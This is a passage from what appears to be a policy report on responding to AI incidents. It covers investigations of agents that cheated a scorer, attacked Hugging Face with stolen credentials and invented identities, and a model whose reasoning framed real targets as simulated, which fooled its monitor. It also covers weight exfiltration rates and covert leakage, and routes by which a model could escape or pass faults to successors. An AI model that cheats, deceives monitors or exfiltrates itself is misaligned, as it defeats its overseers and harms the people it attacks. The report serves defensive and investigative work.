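| A lasting harmful aim | Give it chances to pursue the suspected aim that would not help with its task | It takes them, and tries to hide this from people |

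Several of these can be true at once. Anthropic's July account rested on faulty instructions, so its researchers replayed parts of Mythos 5's run with altered evidence. They added clues that the internet was real at the point where the model was about to commit to uploading the package. The share of replays in which the model said the internet was or might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but it went ahead about as often as before. Telling the model outright that the host was live on the public internet stopped the original plan every time, although in 22% of replays the model looked for a simulated place to upload the package instead.

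The false instruction therefore contributed but can't explain everything. When Anthropic showed separate copies of Mythos 5 each piece of evidence on its own, they judged that 79% of the pieces came from real systems. During the run, the model's reasoning had clearly reached that conclusion only about 1% of the time. Anthropic calls this biased reasoning, meaning that the model interpreted the evidence in whatever way let it continue. Correct instructions also became less effective within a few turns. A reminder of which systems were in scope stopped the model in 90% of replays if it came immediately before the next action, but in only 40% if the model had taken three more turns since.

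AISI published an incident report on August 4. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) notes that AISI had deliberately given the model internet access, so a leaky sandbox cannot explain what happened. According to the Institute for Security and Technology, AISI recorded 17 unsanctioned actions, 15 by a Mythos 5 agent and two by GPT-5.6 Sol. In the most serious case, an agent invented online identities to get malicious code into an open-source project, but a human maintainer recognised the attempt and refused the code. AISI found no evidence of harm. It described the case as the first in which risks from autonomy and deception had appeared clearly in a real setting without specific prompting.

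Broken tasks contributed heavily to the cheating at OpenAI. ExploitGym's developers estimate that 30–40% of its targets are impossible to exploit in the required way, and the agents that looked for a way to cheat usually had impossible tasks. But impossible tasks don't explain why the agents were willing to attack another company. Anthropic built a simplified imitation of the Hugging Face attack, again with a task that no model could complete honestly. None of the eight ordinary Claude models it tested carried out the attack, but a version of Opus 4.8 that researchers had deliberately trained to cheat did so in 38% of runs. This is fairly good evidence for learned cheating as an explanation, though a model may behave differently in an imitation.

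Anthropic also found a probable contributor in Mythos 5's training. The company had left out exercises that reward a model for accepting failure when it meets a legitimate obstacle, partly because employees found the version without them more usable. A comparison model trained with a broader set of these exercises scored 2.8 for biased reasoning, against 4.1 for Mythos 5, on a scale from 1 to 10 where lower is better. Anthropic now calls the omission a mistake but has not identified a single root cause.

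None of the investigators found much sign of a lasting harmful aim. Anthropic's models stayed within the exercises they had been given, and OpenAI's agents mostly tried to deceive an automated scorer and seldom tried to deceive people. However, some of OpenAI's agents ruined their own chance of passing to gather information for the others, which is harder to explain as simple cheating. One OpenAI researcher suggested that they may have done this because the company trains some agents to collaborate, but investigating the cause was outside the remit of Greenblatt's team.

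### What would clear a model

A single instance of good behaviour is weak evidence of how a model usually behaves. In July Anthropic was somewhat encouraged that a research model had stopped attacking once it realised its target was real. When researchers later replayed the run from that point, the model stopped only about 5.5% of the time.

Clean results in a simulation are also weak evidence, and bad results can be hard to interpret, because the model may recognise the test. In a simulated hacking exercise, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Mythos 5.1. The two newer models did so only after stating, correctly, that their surroundings were fake. Anthropic does not know how well these results predict what they would do to a real company.

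Investigators would have a stronger case for clearing a model if they identified the cause of its behaviour and correctly predicted, in writing, how it would act in situations nobody had tried. Removing the supposed cause would also have to end the behaviour, and restoring it would have to bring the behaviour back. The explanation would have to cover every case found in a search of past activity. If the evidence falls short of this, investigators should report the behaviour as unexplained and keep the model suspended.

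### Keeping a stopped model available for study

Locking a model away, as OpenAI did with its research model, makes these tests impossible. Anthropic could still run its models, and its replays did much to overturn the company's first explanation.

A company still has good reason to fear running a model that has just attacked someone, and to worry that "research" will become an excuse for keeping it in use. Anthropic's longer replays offer a safer way to study a model. Another Claude model simulated the responses from outside systems, so the suspect model's commands reached nothing real. The simulation was imperfect and may have changed the model's behaviour, but keeping the model contained is worth that drawback. The company can immediately stop all ordinary use and give investigators an isolated copy connected only to simulated systems.

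### Using AI to investigate AI

Greenblatt's team of three could not read more than a thousand transcripts, many of them millions of tokens (fragments of words) long. So they gave most of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the attack.

GPT-5.6 Sol often adopted the viewpoint of the agents it was reviewing. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to submit a malicious change to Hugging Face's code under an innocent-sounding label. The model's summary did not make clear that this was malicious and deceptive. When the team asked for a second review, another copy of the model replied that the first might have overstated the problem, since the other agents had approved the change. The team never caught the model lying, but was not confident it would have noticed a lie.

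Anthropic also used Claude to review Claude, and found that a suspect model's reasoning can mislead the model checking it. One of Anthropic's monitors flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions during the package incident, because the written reasoning described everything as simulated. With the reasoning removed, the same monitor flagged about 50%.

Investigators should have reviewers examine the model's actions both with and without its reasoning. At least one reviewing model should come from a different developer. A company that does not want to send its transcripts to a competitor can run an openly available model on its own machines, as Hugging Face did when it investigated the break-in. People should also read a random sample of the transcripts, because a biased reviewer will choose unrepresentative examples.

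### The METR and Redwood inquiry

Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Greenblatt of Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI, in three visits between July 29 and August 16, and spoke in some depth with nine of its researchers. OpenAI set the period under study as June 26 to July 13, though almost all the evidence dated from July 7 or later. The investigators and OpenAI agreed on seven questions, covering which models took part, their instructions, the sequence of events, the agents' reasoning, any concealment, any collaboration, and whether ExploitGym had contributed. The resulting study was 91 pages long, according to Fortune, and OpenAI's own report was 37.

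Its main findings were:

- The 1,200 or so agents on the message board exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face.
- About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on the research model and about 5% on GPT-5.6 Sol.
- Of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, 97 wanted information about the scorer or access to it. The team had no time to check this AI-made classification in detail.
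- Between three and six agents considered alerting a person to what was happening. None did.

The inquiry also found that the agents broke into Hugging Face mainly to look for clues about how to fool the scorer. Early reports said they did it to steal answers, but they could already produce the answer to any task. They believed that the scorer would read their transcripts and fail them for cheating. OpenAI was not running that check, so the agents could have passed by submitting the answers they already had.

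The team could not examine how training had produced the behaviour, whether it was part of a wider pattern, or whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. OpenAI's safeguards were also out of scope. OpenAI could remove any non-public information, and it allowed only thirty verbatim excerpts of the agents' reasoning. The team states that, except where noted, the redactions removed nothing important to its conclusions.

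Critics complained that OpenAI had chosen the dates, limited the questions and denied access to the main model. Some argued against calling the inquiry independent, because OpenAI could edit the result and did not have to invite back researchers who displeased it. In OpenAI's defense, it did not have to let anyone in. It invited the team back twice when the evidence proved incomplete, and supplied over a thousand transcripts that it attested were unredacted. METR took no payment, though it accepted free use of OpenAI's models for the analysis. Greenblatt calls the exercise an "excellent precedent".

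The access was deep enough to make the account of the agents' behaviour credible, but the critics' concern about goodwill is fair. Greenblatt and his colleagues stand by their conclusions, but acknowledge that their worry about discouraging companies from inviting investigators in affected some of their drafting and redaction decisions.

### What each organisation disclosed

OpenAI disclosed the most about its response, including the warnings its staff had missed. Its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* says outside advisers, including the security company CrowdStrike, validated key findings. OpenAI revealed much less about how it had trained the research model, and withheld some of that information from the METR and Redwood study as intellectual property.

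Anthropic disclosed more about causes. It published the results of its experiments, the training decision it regretted and the Mythos 5 transcript, which lets outsiders test its interpretation. It has also agreed to better terms for an outside investigation than OpenAI, which allowed six days. METR gets eight weeks to investigate all four incidents, and it and Anthropic can extend the investigation. METR may see transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, and Anthropic employees may share confidential information with it.

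In early August, the Institute for Security and Technology judged AISI's report the most comprehensive, but OpenAI's technical report and Anthropic's September assessment had not yet come out. AISI sells no models, so it had less to lose by being frank, although it was still reporting on its own tests. It counted 15 actions by Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol, but we can't use those counts to rank the models without knowing how many chances each had to take such actions.

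### Is air accident investigation a good model?

On July 28, METR published a proposal, *How independent researchers could investigate AI propensities after misalignment incidents*. According to The Decoder, METR wants companies to log incidents systematically and investigate the worst ones in depth, with independent researchers leading or reviewing the work. The investigators would ask what drove the misbehaviour, which parts of training produced it, and whether the company's planned fixes would address the cause. They would need to run the models, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data. A full investigation could take weeks or months, so a narrower one could establish the basic facts first.

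Companies could not investigate every incident this thoroughly, since METR had already documented 44 by May. METR (2026) grades incidents by overreach (how far an agent knowingly exceeded its limits) and deceptiveness (what it did to avoid detection). An incident that scores high on both is a natural candidate for a full inquiry.

Air accident investigations already work this way in many countries. An independent public body has a legal right to the wreckage and the flight recorders. Its purpose is to prevent future accidents, not to determine liability. The manufacturer's engineers take part because they know the aircraft best, but the investigators control the inquiry and write the report.

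Most of this would suit AI companies. An airline can't choose which days of a flight's history investigators examine, and investigators with a legal right of access don't have to worry about being invited back. Giving outsiders access does carry a security risk. In August METR disclosed that attackers had stolen one of its keys for using public models and later probed its systems, though it believes they reached nothing sensitive. So investigators should work on the company's premises when they handle weights or training data, as Greenblatt's team did with its transcripts.

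The technical work would be quite different from that of a plane crash investigation. A misaligned model could falsify the records of its actions, or behave better when it detects that it is being investigated. But investigators can rerun a model hundreds of times from the moment before it went wrong, which is impossible with a crash.

The pace of aviation investigations suits AI less well. A final report often takes a year or more, which is acceptable for an aircraft that will fly for decades. But Anthropic had already produced Mythos 5.1 by the time it published its assessment of Mythos 5. An AI investigator would need to issue preliminary findings within weeks and share them with other developers, who may be training their next models in the same way.

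The way aviation handles near misses may be at least as useful. In the United States, pilots can report their own mistakes to a confidential system run by NASA, and they often avoid a penalty by doing so. OpenAI employees saw the agents' message board in May, before the agents reached Hugging Face. A similar system would have given the employees somewhere to report this near miss and given investigators a reason to look at it then.

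## Responding when model weights are stolen or leaked

A company can suspend the copies of a model that it runs, but not a copy that a thief runs elsewhere. The thief can also retrain the model to remove its refusals. O'Brien and colleagues concede that their deployment corrections are largely unenforceable for models whose weights are public. The company therefore has to do most of the useful work before the transfer finishes. After that, it can only limit what the holder can do.

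### Using a model and holding its weights

The outsiders who got into Anthropic's Mythos Preview reportedly used the model without taking its weights. Criminals do the same when they steal companies' login credentials for AI services and resell the access, a practice called "LLMJacking". *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches* (Greig, 2026) reports that some victims ran up charges of over $100,000 in a day, but the losses stop when the victim cancels the credentials. OpenAI could likewise stop the agents that attacked Hugging Face, because the model was running on OpenAI's own machines.

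Someone with access can also try to copy a model's abilities. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) warns that an attacker might recover approximate weights by querying a model over time, or train an imitation on its answers. According to *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera and colleagues, 2026), such imitations usually perform much worse than the original. The company can limit or block these queries, but not queries to a stolen copy.

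Intruders reportedly reached model weights at Fireworks AI, which runs and trains models for other companies. They used its internal credentials in early October 2026, and on October 24 they got into its development machines through an outside cloud provider. In its first notice, on October 9, Fireworks reported no sign that model data had leaked, according to 杨 (2026), in *Fireworks AI更新安全事件通报*. A month later the company said the early October breach had affected "secrets, datasets and incomplete models" in a limited number of accounts, as Claims Journal's *Nvidia-Backed Fireworks AI Notifies Customers of Its Second Hack in Weeks* (2026) reports.

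Unfinished models from a few customers are a much smaller loss than a finished frontier model, and the intruders seem mainly to have wanted access they could resell. But the month's delay matters for planning because, in the first days after a break-in, "no evidence that weights were taken" may only mean that the investigation is unfinished.

### How long a transfer takes

The time needed to copy a model is its size in bits divided by the rate at which data can leave. The weights of a model with a trillion parameters, each stored in 16 bits, fill 2 terabytes, but a thief could compress them first. Brown and colleagues shrank a small model about 16-fold. Companies compress models much less for everyday use, but a thief can repair the damage from heavier compression by retraining the model. In this case, retraining used about 0.01% as much data as the original training, and the model's score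 on a standard knowledge test fell by 1.6%.

| Outgoing rate | Full copy (2 terabytes) | Compressed copy (125 gigabytes) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 gigabits per second | 2 minutes 40 seconds | 10 seconds |
| 10 gigabits per second | 27 minutes | 1 minute 40 seconds |
| 1 gigabit per second | 4.4 hours | 17 minutes |
| 100 megabits per second | 1.9 days | 2.8 hours |
| 10 megabits per second | 19 days | 28 hours |
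| 1 megabit per second | 6 months | 12 days |

The small model had 1.5 billion parameters, and nobody has shown publicly that a frontier model would still work after the same compression. But Brown and colleagues found signs that larger models compress more easily, so it is safer to plan using the right-hand column.

Under OpenAI's alert rules, up to an hour can pass before staff pause a suspicious activity. A compressed copy of the weights would take less than 20 minutes to transfer at 1 gigabit per second. At 100 megabits per second it would take nearly three hours, so staff who used the whole hour would still have nearly two hours left.

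A company can give itself more time to respond to a theft by capping the rate at which data leaves the machines that hold its weights. In May 2025 Anthropic described preliminary limits of this kind, along with systems that can block suspicious traffic. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft standard for resisting attacks by the most capable states, goes further and puts the cap in hardware, so that it holds even if nobody notices the theft. The cap has to apply to the total leaving all the machines, since a thief could take a small piece from each of thousands of servers.

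For a compressed copy of the weights to take a full day to send out, the cap would have to be about 12 megabits per second. That is tight, since 10,000 agents each writing 50 tokens a second, at roughly 32 bits a token, produce 16 megabits per second, but it may be workable. The draft standard suggests keeping the model's reasoning inside the secure area and sending out only its results, which would probably bring the total under the cap. The monitors that read the reasoning would then have to run inside too. Larger transfers would have to leave on encrypted drives, and Thiergart and colleagues admit that this might make training one model across distant data centres infeasible.

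Slower transfers also give defenders more chances to notice a theft. Brown and colleagues estimate a thief's chance of success as (1 − *p*)<sup>*T*</sup>, where *p* is the daily chance of detection and *T* is the theft's length in days. With a 5% daily chance of detection and a rate of 1 megabit per second, a thief would succeed less than once in 10,000 attempts when taking the full copy, but 55% of the time when taking the compressed copy. A company that sets its cap using the uncompressed size would badly overestimate its safety.

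A thief who controls the server might also hide pieces of the weights in the model's ordinary answers. Companies can look for this by checking whether the model would really have given each answer. *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (2026) tested such a check on four models and found that some leaks of a few hundredths of a bit per token went undetected for at least 250 responses. At 0.03 bits per token, the 10,000 agents above would need about two years to leak the compressed copy, by which time the copy would be obsolete. But they could leak a 256-bit encryption key in about 8,500 tokens, and a thief who already had an encrypted copy of the weights could use the key to decrypt it.

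### Suspected, partial and confirmed theft

| What staff know | What they do |
|---|---|
| Theft is suspected: unexplained traffic or an odd login near the weights | Cut all outgoing connections from the machines that hold weights, block the accounts involved, and save the network records |
| Theft is partial: some data has left | Also change keys and passwords, lock the remaining copies, identify the missing files and look for a second route out |
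| Theft is confirmed: a complete copy is outside, or may be | Also establish which checkpoint left and what it can do, warn those most exposed, and strengthen defences against it |

Staff should cut the connections on suspicion alone, because a mistaken cut delays work by a few hours and agents inside the secure area can often keep working. Whoever is on call should be able to cut them without permission, and traffic above the cap should trigger the cut automatically. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) also recommends identity checks for privileged users and a way to revoke their access quickly.

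New encryption keys protect only the copies the company still holds, not a copy that was taken unencrypted or together with its old key.

If 125 gigabytes have left a 2-terabyte store, the thief may appear to have 6% of the model but could have all of it in compressed form. Staff should assume the copy is complete unless they can show which files left and that nobody had compressed them. If the copy is incomplete, the thief will probably come back for the rest, because part of a model is worth far less than the whole. Brown and colleagues examined a "moving target" defence against slow theft, in which the company keeps changing the stored weights. Pieces taken before and after a change should not fit together.

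After a confirmed theft, staff need to know which checkpoint was stolen. An early one may be much weaker than the final model, while a helpful-only version would follow the thief's instructions immediately. Staff should judge the danger from tests run with safeguards off. If no such tests exist for that checkpoint, they should run them on an isolated copy. They also need to check whether the thief took training code and research notes, which could help in building a successor.

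The company should then warn the people whom the model's abilities put most at risk. If the model is good at hacking, these include the makers of widely used software and the operators of power and payment systems. The company can also use its own copy to find the flaws that the stolen one would find, so that the owners can fix them first. The company has a short head start, because the thief still has to find suitable hardware and get the model running. If the model could help someone make a biological weapon, the company should warn health authorities and companies that sell synthetic DNA, which can screen orders more strictly. Legal deadlines for reporting the incident may also have started.

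Someone who has a model's weights can use them to search for prompts that defeat its safeguards. Those prompts may also work on related models that the company still sells, so those products may need attention too. If the stolen model was trained on internal code or messages, the company needs to replace any passwords they contained.

### Who has the copy

A state that steals a model will probably keep it secret and run it in its own data centres, beyond the reach of takedown requests and the police. Thiergart and colleagues plan for operations comparable to 1,000 experts working for years on budgets of up to $1 billion. Intruders with such resources will likely have several ways back in. The company should ask its government for help early, communicate over systems that the intruders can't read, and rebuild compromised machines. It should also assume that the stolen model will stay useful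 to the state for as long as it remains near the frontier.

An insider can avoid every network limit by carrying the weights out on a drive. Anthropic's two-party authorisation makes this harder for one person acting alone. If it happens anyway, there may be only one stolen copy for the first few hours. The company should quickly block the person's access, preserve building and device records, and go to the police and the courts before the copy reaches anyone else.

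Criminals are more likely than other thieves to sell a stolen model or demand a ransom for it. Paying does not guarantee that they will delete it, so the company should continue its warnings whether or not it negotiates. Some criminals may not realise what they have, and could learn it from a detailed public statement.

A model that copies itself calls for a different response from theft by a person, because the copy can act without anyone directing it and other instances of the same model may still be working inside the company, perhaps on the response itself. Staff should suspend all those instances and use other tools for the response. They should also look for rented servers, payments and new accounts, because the copy needs somewhere to run. Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, warns that such a system could leave dormant copies on other machines, and that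 responders who lift containment before finding them all would have to start again. Thiergart and colleagues treat a model trying to escape as a kind of insider threat. Many of the same defences apply, but their draft contains no measures specific to escaping models.

Responders may not know in the first hour whether they are dealing with a person or a model. Agents can use stolen human credentials, as OpenAI's agents did, and a human attacker can work through an agent. Cutting the connections and suspending the model's sessions makes sense in both cases.

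### What can be done about a copy outside

Takedown requests work poorly once a model is public. In early 2023 Meta gave approved researchers the weights of its LLaMA models, and within two weeks someone had posted them for anyone to download. Meta asked websites to remove copies, but the files kept circulating. Requests won't stop anyone determined to get a stolen model, but they are still worth sending because they slow casual users and make it harder to build a business on it.

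Cloud providers can do more, because a large model needs expensive hardware. At 200 gigabytes of memory per chip, the 2-terabyte model needs ten chips just to hold its weights. Compressing the weights fourfold, which is common in normal use, cuts this to three chips, and an order that small would not stand out. Providers are more likely to notice someone running thousands of copies. They can therefore help most against a criminal or an escaped model trying to operate at scale, and very little against a state with its own data centres.

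A provider also needs a way to recognise the model. An exact digital fingerprint of the files no longer matches once the thief alters them. Brown and colleagues found that a forensic watermark, a hidden pattern in the weights, was cheap and reasonably robust. If the company marks each copy differently, the pattern can also show where a leak began. This helps investigators and courts, but it does not disable the model. A model from the French developer Mistral leaked in January 2024, and people were already using it when the company's chief executive said that the copy was watermarked and had come from an employee of an early customer.

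Police can seize machines and arrest sellers, which helps most when few copies exist. If copies have already spread, an arrest may deter the next thief but won't get the model back. Fireworks reported its breaches to law enforcement and hired outside investigators.

### RAND's options for a rogue AI

If an escaped model spread around the world and threatened a catastrophe, companies and police would not be equipped to handle it. In a RAND paper, *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, Vermeer (2025) considers three actions the United States might take alone and at short notice.

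The most drastic option is to detonate nuclear weapons high above the Earth so that their electromagnetic pulses destroy electronics below. Each detonation would produce a strong pulse over only about 100,000 square kilometres, so covering a tenth of the world's land would take roughly 150. Data centre walls might protect much of the equipment inside, while the pulses could wreck the power grids that people depend on. Other nuclear powers might also mistake the detonations for an attack and retaliate.

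Shutting down the internet would be less destructive but might not work. Nine of the 12 organisations that run the root servers of the internet's address system have their headquarters in the United States. If all 12 shut down, stored copies of the addresses would keep most connections working for about a day, and a capable AI could operate without the address system. Physically disconnecting the network would involve more than 1,000 exchange points and 600 undersea cables. Even a successful shutdown would only contain the AI, and people would then have to hunt for it without the internet.

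The last option is to release other AI tools against the rogue AI. "Digital vermin" would copy themselves onto computers and use up the processing power it needs, while "hunter/killer" AI would find and delete it. Vermeer considers these relatively more likely to work, but highly speculative. A hunter/killer under tight human control might lose to an opponent without such limits, but giving it more freedom might turn it into a second rogue AI. Its one advantage is that governments could give it whole data centres, while the rogue AI would have to scavenge for computers.

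Vermeer concludes that existing tools probably offer no effective solution, that coordination must begin before a crisis, and that prevention is therefore essential. This pessimism seems justified for the extreme case Vermeer examines, in which the AI is already everywhere or soon will be. The paper deliberately leaves out local measures such as cutting power to a data centre. These look much more promising in the first hours after an escape, when there may be only a few copies and each still needs costly hardware. Gruetzemacher's framework also starts with isolating particular systems, then moves to denying computing power, splitting networks and, as a last resort, shutting down power supplies.

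Local measures depend on knowing where to look for the model, and the company that built it is best placed to help. The company's emergency plan should include a file on each of its most capable models, ready to send to cloud providers and the government. The file should describe the hardware the model needs, its watermark, the outside accounts it has used, and what it can do without its safeguards.

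## When automated research outruns supervision

Automated research can go wrong without an obvious sign, such as a stolen model or a hacked server, to alert staff. In this emergency, AI systems do so much of a company's research that its models become more capable, or unsafe changes build up in its code and training data, faster than people can check. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (2025) treats these as two related types of risk, one from automating the research and one from rapid gains in capability. A company can face either without the other. It might lose track of what its agents are changing while its models improve at the usual pace, or it might check every change and still end up with a model that its safeguards can't handle.

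### Why there may be no alarm

Suppose that one in every 1,000 changes that agents make to a company's code slightly weakens a safeguard, and that reviewers catch 90% of the bad changes they read. If agents make 1,000 changes a day and people read them all, one bad change gets through every ten days. If agents make 20,000 changes a day and people can read only 2,000, about 18 bad changes get through every day. The company is now far less safe, but no single change would justify calling the incident commander.

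Anthropic has warned of a similar risk in the models themselves, where rare faults could build on one another, becoming more common and harder to explain until people can no longer control the models, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code*.

Supervisors also need help from AI systems to keep up with AI. EleutherAI's *Dynamical models of AI governability* treats this as a race. As long as people can catch and correct uncooperative behaviour, AI systems help them to supervise. If people fall behind, they lose that help and may never catch up. The outcome is hard to predict, because more capable systems will be better both at evading monitors and at building them. But the possibility of permanently falling behind is a good reason to respond while supervision still works.

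People have to supervise a model's judgement as well as its code, and judgement is harder to check. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes how Anthropic compared Claude with human researchers at difficult points in real research sessions. Claude matched the human's judgement about the next step 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% by April 2026. As that figure rises, supervisors will have less reason to overrule the model and will be less likely to notice when they should. Agents may also speed up work on capabilities more than work on safety, because test scores quickly show whether a model has improved, while safety research seldom has such a clear measure.

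### How a fault could reach the next model

Apollo Research's *A Loss of Control Threat Map for AI Research and Development* (2026) describes ways a company could lose control of AI systems by using them for AI research. The central danger in the map is that a misaligned model passes its misalignment on to its successors. The map covers only pathways in which the AI system carries out the steps without human involvement.

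In the map, Apollo assumes that the system works on AI research, is highly capable, and is both misaligned and inclined to scheme. In an emergency, a company can quickly change only the first of these conditions. It can take a model off research work within minutes, but it may need months to establish whether the model is scheming. Apollo does not assume that the system acts perfectly or escapes detection, so a response is still possible.

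A research model could influence its successor at most of the ordinary steps in building one:

| Route to the successor | Last good moment to interrupt it | What staff can do |
|---|---|---|
| Training data that the model writes or selects | Before the data enters a training run | Hold the data and test its effect on a small model |
| Training code, including what earns a reward | Before the run starts | Have a person approve the exact version, then lock it |
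| Tests and monitors for the successor | Before anyone relies on the results | Build some tests without the model's help and compare |
| Choice of experiments and reports of their results | Before managers commit computing power | Repeat the few results that matter most |
| A training run that nobody authorised | While it is still using the company's computers | Match each running job to the person who approved it and stop the rest |

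Staff can interrupt three of these routes (training data, training code and the choice of experiments) before a large training run starts, so that is the best time for a compulsory check. Once the run has finished, the company has to trace and undo the damage, and rolling back AI-written code isn't enough to do that.

### What the 2026 figures would have triggered

Without an alarming event to react to, a company needs to decide in advance which measurements should make it slow down. One candidate is the share of research that AI leads. Anthropic put this at 26% in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes an extrapolation by the writer Benjamin Todd in which Claude leads Anthropic's research by mid-2027 and plausibly does nearly all of it by the end of that year.

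A trigger at 10% or 20% would have fired in time to be useful. But the share is a poor measure of supervision, since a company that carefully checks the 26% may be safer than one that leaves 5% unchecked. Anthropic also based its estimate on ratings from its own models. If one of them were misaligned, its ratings would affect whether the trigger fired.

A second candidate is the rate at which capabilities improve, which METR spent eleven weeks at Anthropic measuring. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) lacks most of the evidence that its staff found most informative, because Anthropic redacted it. The public part relies mainly on an index that combines many benchmarks. Scores on the index have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the preceding 19 months, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8 (Bot Mutiny, *METR Estimates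 Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast*, 2026). Other ways of analysing the benchmarks give anything from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other companies' models gives 1.4 (Lorica, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, 2026). METR tentatively guesses that AI assistance accounts for about 80% of the acceleration.

With a range this wide, whether a trigger set at double the old pace fires could depend on who does the analysis. In August, for example, Anthropic said in a public document that AI had sped up its research considerably but had not yet made it twice as fast. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version put the central estimate just below two and called it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk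 Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought that those models had plausibly crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. A company could avoid this kind of dispute by having the trigger fire when the top of the range, rather than the middle, reaches the threshold.

Pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts unfamiliar text before reinforcement learning begins, gave a much stronger signal. OpenAI published the figures for 13 of its models in November, and Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted a trend to them in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, a 7.1-fold acceleration that would have exceeded almost any alarm threshold.

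It might have fired for the wrong reason, though. The LessWrong user gw (2026) argues in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then applied two years of accumulated human research at once. The data fit this fairly well, since loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, as Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*. General capability indices also show no matching break in trend. METR researchers hypothesize that this is because models differ in how well they use additional output, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026).

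Anthropic's acceleration may have an innocent explanation too. The blogger nostalgebraist notes in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* that OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, and that Anthropic's did the same in late 2025. Anthropic may have got the same one-off gain a year later. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* also found a speed-up around the arrival of reasoning models on three of its four measures.

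If a model improves faster than staff can test it, they need more time, whether people or models did the research. The cause matters more for deciding how to respond. A one-off jump requires only a longer round of testing, but if the improvement comes from a feedback loop, the model will soon improve too fast for the next round as well. Davidson (2026) describes this loop in *Updates from METR report*. More capable models supply more research labour, which increases the total research effort, which produces more capable models. Davidson thinks the recent doubling rules out the strongest claims that a shortage of computing power would prevent the loop, but that a shortage could still slow it later.

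Estimates of how much AI speeds up research can depend on who is asked, as they have at Google DeepMind. In October, Decrypt reported that the company saw no significant speed-up in its own progress, even though AI wrote most of its production code. By the end of November, according to The News International, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the company's leaders, was calling AI's help in building its own successors a major factor in recent gains. Both statements may be defensible, since the first rested on an index and the second was a general remark in an interview. A trigger should therefore specify what is measured, how it is measured, and who calculates it, and that person should not be running the research.

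A third candidate, the fraction of work that people review, measures supervision directly. DeepMind said that about 88% of its code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute, but someone can steer an agent towards a goal without reading what it produced. A company would therefore need to count actual reviews.

The fourth is the computing power used by unattended agents. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes that companies log every workload. For research jobs, the log would record the owner, the agent that started the job, and any jobs or agents that the job started. Dean and Larsen designed the log so that outsiders could verify a slowdown, but a company could also use it to add up the hours used by jobs that no person had approved. They think their basic method is too easy to cheat, and that extra auditing could reduce the error to about 6%. An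 outside auditor therefore couldn't use a trigger that depended on a change of two or three percentage points. The company could use finer figures, provided that its agents can't edit the log.

### A trigger based on the review backlog

Most of these measures describe how fast research is going. A company also needs to know whether its reviewers are keeping up, which an on-call engineer can check by looking at the review backlog.

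Suppose a company has 50 reviewers for changes that could affect safety, and each can properly review 12 a day, for a total of 600. Agents submit 500 such changes a day at first, and the number grows by 10% a week. These figures are invented, but the growth rate is plausible. Claude's share of Anthropic's research rose from 1% to 26% in six months, which is growth of about 13% a week.

| Week | Submitted per day | Reviewed per day | Backlog at end of week | Wait for a new change |
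|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 500 | 500 | 0 | None |
| 2 | 550 | 550 | 0 | None |
| 3 | 605 | 600 | 25 | Under an hour |
| 4 | 666 | 600 | 355 | 0.6 days |
| 5 | 732 | 600 | 1,015 | 1.7 days |
| 6 | 805 | 600 | 2,040 | 3.4 days |
| 7 | 886 | 600 | 3,470 | 5.8 days |
| 8 | 974 | 600 | 5,340 | 8.9 days |

The company sets two triggers. A warning goes to the head of research when submissions exceed reviews on five working days in a row. The incident commander has to act when a new change would wait more than three days, which means a backlog above 1,800. The warning comes at the end of week 3, when the backlog is still trivial. The second trigger fires on the fourth day of week 6, with 1,835 changes waiting. The company therefore has 14 working days after the warning to fix the problem before it becomes an emergency.

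Hiring ten more reviewers would raise capacity to 720 submissions a day, but daily submissions would pass that in week 5, only two weeks later than without the new hires. If the company instead limits agents to 400 submissions a day as soon as the second trigger fires, reviewers will clear the backlog in a little over nine working days, compared with 27 if it waits until the end of week 8.

The danger of the backlog depends on whether changes take effect before review. If they have to wait, the backlog mainly delays research, and the risk is that impatient managers will drop the review requirement. If they take effect immediately and one in 1,000 weakens a safeguard, about two of the 1,835 changes in the backlog are already weakening one.

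The obvious way to cheat is to review faster. Reviewers who read 24 changes a day instead of 12 would clear the backlog but miss much more. The company can guard against this by planting 50 harmless test flaws a week among the real changes. If reviewers normally catch 80% of them, a trigger that fires when they catch fewer than 35 would fire by mistake in about 3% of weeks. If hurried reviewers caught only half, it would fire almost every week. Reviews by AI systems could also count towards capacity if those systems, like human reviewers, keep catching planted flaws, including subtle ones.

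### Slowing the research down

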